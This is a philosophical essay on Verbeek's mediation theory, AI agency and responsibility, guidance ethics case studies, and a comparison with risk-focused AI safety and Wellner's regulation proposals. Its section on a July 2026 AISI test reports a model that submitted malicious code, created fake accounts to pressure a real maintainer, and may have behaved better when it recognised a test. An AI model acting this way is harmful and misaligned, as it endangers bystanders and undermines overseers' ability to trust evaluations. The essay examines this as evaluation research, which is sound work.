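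Responsibility is a harder question. The anthropologist F. Allan Hanson defends a view close to Verbeek's in a 2014 volume that Verbeek co-edited. He argues that a deed has moral significance only if whoever or whatever did it includes a rational human component. This is why nobody holds a bird of prey morally responsible for eating a lamb, or a toilet for flooding a bathroom. It also means that a recruitment program cannot be a moral agent by itself. But Hanson adds that all the elements necessary for a deed share the moral responsibility for it. This makes the objection strong again, because an applicant whom the program unfairly rejected cannot demand anything from the program for its share of the responsibility.

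Reserving agency for humans solves only part of this problem. Fritz and colleagues list eight candidates for responsibility when such a system does harm, including the algorithm developers, the people who supplied the training data, the managers and the users. Their proposal removes the AI system from the list but doesn't determine how to divide responsibility among the rest. Verbeek's theory doesn't either, but it draws attention to what each of them could see and influence, which a fair division would have to take into account.

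Arzroomchilar and Novotný object that binoculars provide a framework for looking, but only the person looks. They quote Verbeek's earlier reply, from 2014, that it misreads him to say that technologies "in themselves" have the agency people normally attribute only to humans. But they consider this at odds with the rest of his theory, which treats humans and artifacts alike as parts of one whole. Hanson's requirement of a rational human component would supply the missing distinction between humans and artifacts, though they do not find that requirement in Verbeek.

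They also point out that natural objects would share in agency too. If a gun shares in the agency when Mary kills someone with it, so would a stone she used instead. Verbeek could accept this and still treat the gun differently, because it has designers and manufacturers who could have made it another way.

Their remaining objection matters most for AI. They say that Verbeek leaves no room to distinguish a knife from an autonomous car, which has to "decide" how to react in traffic situations it has never met before. His 2013 chapter does contain a way of telling artifacts apart. Using a scheme by the design researcher Nynke Tromp, it sorts their influence on people by strength and visibility:

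| | Visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | a speed bump | a tall building without a lift |
| **Weak** | a seat-belt alarm | a coffee machine placed where colleagues will meet |

This scheme measures how an artifact influences people, but not how much it does without them, so the objection stands. A building without a lift strongly influences people but does nothing, while an autonomous car selects its own response to what happens on the road. Arzroomchilar and Novotný even allow that an AI robot might one day count as a full moral agent. If one did, nobody could dismiss the idea of an artificial rival as a confusion about agency, and people would have to judge the robot by what it did.

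### Whose purposes does an AI system serve?

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff also refuses to describe AI systems as autonomous agents, but for a political reason. His *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI* (2025) describes AI as a technology that structures people's social relations, their access to the world and their relationship with themselves. Much of this description fits Verbeek's view, but Mühlhoff uses it to draw attention to the companies, data, labour and business models behind a system. He asks where the belief that an AI system acts autonomously comes from and who benefits from it.

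Mühlhoff is more explicit than Verbeek about what kind of claim he is making. He calls his view an ethical stance and says he prefers it because it makes criticism possible, not because it is truer. He adds in passing that the belief in AI agency is also metaphysically wrong. He applies the same reasoning to "value alignment", the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values. He thinks the ethical concern should be how to align the actors, mostly companies, that build and deploy AI, and that this should be done through regulation.

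This shows how the Amsterdam lecture's claim that "AI is not our opponent" could be true and still mislead. Verbeek said that AI was not going to disappear, and he mentioned licences as one practical difficulty of using ChatGPT in teaching. Mühlhoff would ask who gains power when a university buys those licences. Likewise, the monitored employee may have no complaint about the software but a serious one about the employer who uses it. But Mühlhoff's approach has its own weakness, because a company's interests can explain why it released a system but not necessarily why the system then did something the company did not want. Explaining that requires studying the system's behaviour, whether or not one calls the system an agent.

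Yun and colleagues start instead from how AI appears to its users. They argue that conversational and agentic systems "actively propose agency distributions", meaning that a system's behaviour suggests who should do or decide what, and the user can accept, reject or renegotiate that division. For example, a coding tool that rewrites several files in response to a small request in effect proposes a larger role for itself. Their view is close to Verbeek's idea that agency arises between people and technologies, but they add that the technology can propose a division first, which binoculars and a written page cannot do.

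Their evidence comes partly from a study in which people chatted for a month with "Day", a human-like chatbot the researchers had built. Eleven of the 22 participants said that Day had "its own agenda". In a sense it did, since the researchers had given it conversational goals. When they revealed these goals, all the participants revised their view of the chatbot, but they kept talking about what Day "wanted". Explaining how a system works, as Verbeek does with ChatGPT, may therefore do little to stop it from looking like an agent.

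The study also weakens the first step of his argument, in which people see a competitor because AI looks like an agent. Some participants treated Day more like a friend. They felt guilty after trolling it, and one said she had "lost [her] bestie" when a technical reset erased its memory. These reactions show that people can experience AI as another being without seeing it as a rival, although the sample was small and the chatbot was designed to seem human, so the results can't show how common such reactions are. Friendly chatbots also carry a danger that the researchers call "weaponized empathy", because the memory and personalization that make them feel helpful can also make them good at persuading people.

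Users can reject a proposed division of work only if they notice it. Yun and colleagues suggest that software teams review an engineer's prompts together with the resulting code, so that teammates can see how the engineer and the tool arrived at it. They leave open whether such reviews would help engineers keep learning or turn into bureaucracy.

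## What does Verbeek want done about AI, and how does that differ from risk-focused AI safety?

Verbeek wants people to have some say in what technology does, as a software team does when it reviews the prompts for its AI tools. His method is guidance ethics, which he developed with Daniël Tijink of ECP, a Dutch platform on the information society. ECP's *Guidance ethics approach* explains that people debating the ethics of a technology often ask whether to accept it, whereas Verbeek asks how people can deal responsibly with their connections to it.

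### Inside, positive, bottom-up

Verbeek distinguishes his approach as one that works from the inside rather than the outside, is positive rather than negative, and runs bottom-up rather than top-down.

In *Aanpak begeleidingsethiek*, Verbeek and Tijink (2019) want ethicists to accompany a technology while people design, introduce and use it, instead of judging it from outside as in the "opposition model". They argue that technology and society shape each other, as when the printing press contributed to the Reformation, and that moral standards change in the process. This is a good reason for ethicists to stay involved, but a weaker one against outside assessment, because an inspector can share the standards of her time and still be independent of the company she inspects.

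Verbeek accepts negative ethics, which his slides for the International Atomic Energy Agency describe as protection from harm through boundaries based on norms and principles. He even credits regulation with enabling innovation, but then asks, "what about the good?" Positive ethics tries to create the conditions for good outcomes based on values, which leads him to ask, "which values?" Guidance ethics comes after both. An example is a feeding robot for people who cannot eat unaided. It is legitimate to discuss the human contact they might lose, but that discussion would leave out the dignity of being able to eat alone again.

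Verbeek and Tijink's approach is bottom-up: the people who deal with a technology identify the values at stake, rather than receiving them from experts. Verbeek and Tijink treat the many existing ethics codes, such as those of Google, Microsoft and the European Commission's expert group, as inspiration for the discussion.

### What happens in a session

A session starts with the group describing a case, meaning a technology and its setting, in terms an interested outsider could follow. For Verbeek and Tijink, "robotics" would be too general a subject and a robot with a certain serial number too specific, so the group would discuss feeding robots in an institution for people with disabilities.

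The next step is a dialogue about actors, effects and values. The actors include people who never use the technology but are affected by it, as pedestrians are by cars. Participants first list possible effects without judging how likely or desirable they are, then pick out the most relevant. They use these effects to identify the values at stake. Verbeek and Tijink treat emotions such as fear and enthusiasm as clues to these values, because such emotions suggest that the technology puts something valuable at risk or makes it possible.

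The group then looks for ways to change the design of the technology, its surroundings (including rules and agreements), or how people use it. Verbeek and Tijink recommend 10 to 30 participants, with at most 15 in one group, and a good moderator. They set no length for the workshop and expect the conversation to continue afterwards.

One of their cases is an AI system for the psychiatric ward of UMC Utrecht, a Dutch university hospital where staff record hundreds of aggressive incidents a year. The system reads anonymized clinical notes and estimates the chance that a patient will become aggressive within, say, thirty days. In tests it predicted aggression slightly better than the questionnaires staff used for this, and much better than staff's own impressions. The hospital was not yet using it in 2019. With a good estimate, staff and patient could choose a precaution together, such as medication,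 more exercise or a relative staying overnight.

ECP and Nictiz, a Dutch organization for digital healthcare, held a workshop on the case. One worry was that psychiatrists would trust the system blindly. A design option was to show the system's estimate only after the psychiatrist had entered an independent assessment. Options for the system's surroundings included a "red button" that would let a patient or relative have the estimate set aside, and agreements about when staff would use AI at all. Options for its use included training staff to explain the system as they would explain an MRI scan, and telling patients they could ask for a second opinion.

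These suggestions are specific, and the first directly addresses the problem de Boer and Kudina describe, in which doctors lose confidence in their own judgment. But Verbeek and Tijink don't report whether the hospital adopted any of them or whether they worked. A psychiatrist who has to commit to a view first may still abandon it after seeing the machine's number, and patients on a psychiatric ward may find it hard to press a button that contradicts the staff, so someone would have to test for both problems.

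### Where the norms come from

If participants supply the values, they may overlook important ones or favour their own interests. Verbeek and Tijink accept that values differ across cultures and sectors, and that some conflict in almost every case. They give no rule for settling these conflicts.

Hosseini, Nyholm and Le Blanc (2024), in *The Ethics of Developing, Implementing, and Using Advanced Warehouse Technologies*, tried the approach at three Dutch logistics warehouses and a technology supplier. They interviewed 23 engineers, technology advisers, managers and operators about equipment such as mobile robots and automatic sorting machines. They grouped the effects people described into nine categories, including costs, health, privacy and job security. The machines had reduced heavy lifting, for example, but they gave operators exact instructions and left them little to decide. One adviser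 criticized a "prevailing notion that operators do not need autonomy". Another defended tracking each worker's speed and mistakes: "Is that ethical? Yes, it is part of your job".

The interviewees rarely spoke in terms of values, and Hosseini and colleagues conclude that talking to stakeholders is not enough. They compare this approach with a top-down one that borrows four principles from medical ethics, which are to avoid harm, do good, respect autonomy and be just. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel adds responsibility, and Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls add explicability, which roughly means that people can understand how a system works and who is accountable for it. With such principles, justice is still considered even if nobody in the warehouse mentions it. But the principles are too general to determine on their own what to do about a particular sorting machine.

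Hosseini and colleagues therefore propose combining the two through wide reflective equilibrium, a method that goes back to the political philosopher John Rawls. People compare general principles with their judgments about particular cases and adjust both until they fit. The method won't always produce agreement, but it gives participants a reason to revise principles that make no sense on the warehouse floor and habits that can't be justified.

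Their study is only a partial test of guidance ethics, because they interviewed people individually instead of holding the group dialogue that Verbeek and Tijink prefer. They acknowledge that they may have missed conflicts that a group would have brought out. They also asked engineers and advisers which values mattered to them, but their published list of questions for warehouse employees contains no such question. The operators' silence about values is therefore weak evidence that they had none to offer.

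Operators who regret blindly following a machine's instructions are talking about autonomy, even if they don't use the word. Verbeek and Tijink expect such concerns to be translated into values during a session. In the psychiatric case, they suggest that a person who feels watched may be concerned about autonomy or privacy. Whoever does the translating has considerable influence. A short list of principles would help participants check whether the moderator had missed or renamed their concern.

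### Who is missing from the room

Verbeek and Tijink want as many of the affected people as possible to take part, preferably people with the power to act. This makes action more likely afterwards, but it favours managers over operators. Hosseini and colleagues point out that warehouse employees without decision-making power cannot carry out a guideline on fair treatment themselves, and may not speak openly in front of those who can. They also regret leaving out consumers, whose demand for fast delivery adds to the pressure on workers.

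The choice of topic raises the same difficulty before a session begins. Ritter (2024), in *Technological Mediation without Empirical Borders*, argues that society never gives all its members equal space to voice their concerns, so philosophers cannot simply rely on public debate to identify which technologies most need study. Someone also has to organize a guidance session, and a company has little reason to hold one on a system it would rather not discuss.

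The working group that developed the method included Facebook, Microsoft, IBM, the telecoms company KPN, government ministries, the police, care providers and academics, but its member list includes no trade union, patients' association or consumer group. A Facebook representative supplied the case about the company's news feed. The options in that case included removing fake accounts, ranking clickbait lower and teaching users to recognize false news. None of the options would stop Facebook from using engagement to rank posts, although Verbeek and Tijink say engagement is an important factor in the ranking. The objection about power that critics raise against mediation theory therefore also applies to its practical method.

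### How risk-focused AI safety differs

Risk-focused AI safety identifies, measures and reduces harm from AI systems, including systems that act against their developers' intentions. Testers may give a model a task, count how often it does something dangerous, and check whether a safeguard lowers that number. Legislators can also start from risk, as in the European Union's AI Act, which ranks applications by their potential harm (Wellner, 2024, *A Postphenomenological Guide to AI Regulation*).

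| | Guidance ethics | Risk-focused AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How can this technology have a responsible place here? | What harm could this system do, how likely is it, and what would reduce it? |
| Unit studied | one application in one setting | often a model with many possible uses |
| Evidence | the experiences, expectations and values of those involved | tests, investigations of incidents, estimates of risk |
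| Who decides | participants, as far as they have the power to act | mainly developers and regulators |
| Refusal | possible if the technology proves incompatible with people's values | possible if the risk is too high |

The most important difference is the unit of study. Verbeek and Tijink study AI in particular settings rather than in general, because its effects depend on the setting. This works well for the psychiatric system, which has one purpose on one ward. But a general-purpose model is used in many settings, and participants in a session might never discuss a dangerous tendency that rarely appears in any of them. Testing the model, however, would provide little evidence about whether psychiatric patients feel watched.

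The two approaches are closer on rejecting AI systems than their main questions suggest. Verbeek and Tijink write that "not" remains a possible answer to the question "how". They consider rejection last because they think a yes-or-no debate ends the search for better options too early. The drawback is that a group that has spent an afternoon improving a system may be reluctant to reject it. Risk-focused work isn't mainly about rejection either, and much of it concerns safeguards that would let people use a system.

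Verbeek and Tijink also think that people can seldom halt the development of a technology. They wrote this about technology in general in 2019, four years before the Future of Life Institute's letter called for an AI pause, so it is not Verbeek's verdict on that proposal.

Verbeek has said little directly about the gravest risks of AI. His slides list "replacement?" and "uncontrollable?" as worries about AI, opposite hoped-for benefits such as safer reactors, but he takes no position on either there. An announcement on his website for an episode of SURF Sounds, a podcast about technology in education and research, lists discrimination and possible loss of control among the risks of AI, though the podcast makers may have written it. The University of Amsterdam's *Prof. dr. ir. P.P.C.C. (Peter-Paul) Verbeek* lists his publications from 2006 to 2025, and no title mentions loss of control, extinction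 or a pause. Titles are a poor guide to contents, but nothing in these sources justifies attributing to him a view on extinction risk or a pause.

### The July 2026 test

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a security test in which an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, attacked a real software project. The model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. It had internet access, and its safeguards against cyberattacks were switched off. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute reported that no harm resulted.

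The institute then replayed the scenario with changes, which is a typical risk-focused method. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when the institute asked separately, the model often described such an attack as harmful. So ignorance cannot fully explain the attacks, and a model's stated judgment is a poor guide to what it will do. Stakeholders could not have discovered this by talking to one another. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also stated more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognizing a test and might not carry over to ordinary use.

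A guidance session would begin with the people involved, including the maintainer, who had no part in running the test. Participants would probably ask why the model could reach outsiders at all, who was watching, and who could stop it. They might also discuss trust, because maintainers of open software rely on contributions from strangers, and fake accounts give them reason to be more suspicious. An attack rate doesn't measure that change, and even a low rate doesn't settle who is entitled to expose outsiders to the remaining danger.

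But guidance ethics depends on an accurate description of the technology in its setting, which here would have had to include the fact that the model might attack a bystander. Without results like those from the replays, participants would be discussing a system that behaves differently from the one they have. For systems like this, the risk-focused work has to come first so that the dialogue can use its findings.

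### Wellner's proposals for AI law

Galit Wellner tries to combine mediation theory with risk regulation. She starts from the problem that laws listing particular applications can need revision when new technology appears. The first draft of the EU's AI Act appeared in April 2021, before ChatGPT, and legislators had to negotiate changes until December 2023 to cover systems like it. Wellner proposes mapping risks by human-technology relation, since a relation can stay the same when the technique changes.

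She argues that AI calls for new versions of Ihde's four relations, because the system now directs itself at the person. Her notation reverses the arrow, so the hermeneutic relation becomes "I ← (algorithm − dataset)". This partly answers Ritter's complaint that the arrow never runs from the technology to the human in schemas such as those Verbeek published in 2008.

| Wellner's relation | Ihde's relation | Example | Proposal |
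|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bodily relation | embodiment | face recognition | treat identifying people at a demonstration differently from identifying shoppers |
| Maximum opacity | hermeneutic | news feeds, screening of job applicants | disclose the logic behind the system's operation while protecting trade secrets |
| "Her" | alterity | chatbots, autocomplete | disclose the context and any political purpose of a conversation, as well as the fact that a bot is taking part |
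| Background collection | background | data gathering for targeted advertising | make political advertisements visible to everyone and open to reply |

For each relation, Wellner uses three political dimensions from a 2020 chapter by Verbeek. Put simply, she asks in what space something happens, which political actions it helps or hinders, and which issues it brings to public attention. She also wants people to be compensated if they suffer losses or rights violations because a system took over a decision without giving them a choice.

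The advantage of Wellner's map is clearest for techniques that don't exist yet. If someone learned to identify people from a distance by their genes, a rule about bodily relations could cover it without a new law. Wellner prefers this kind of nuance to a blanket ban on real-time face recognition, but it gives less certainty than a ban and is harder to enforce. A camera that a shop installs to recognize customers can also record a demonstration passing its window.

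The July test shows a gap in the map. Its fake accounts resemble the "her" relation, since a machine was posing as people. A duty of disclosure would address a company that chose to deceive users this way, but it would do much less about a model that created such accounts without anyone intending it to. Wellner allows in a footnote that AI may be a risk in itself and not only a channel for other risks, but her proposals mostly concern what companies and political parties must reveal. Legislators would also need evidence like that from the institute's replays to regulate the model's own behavior.
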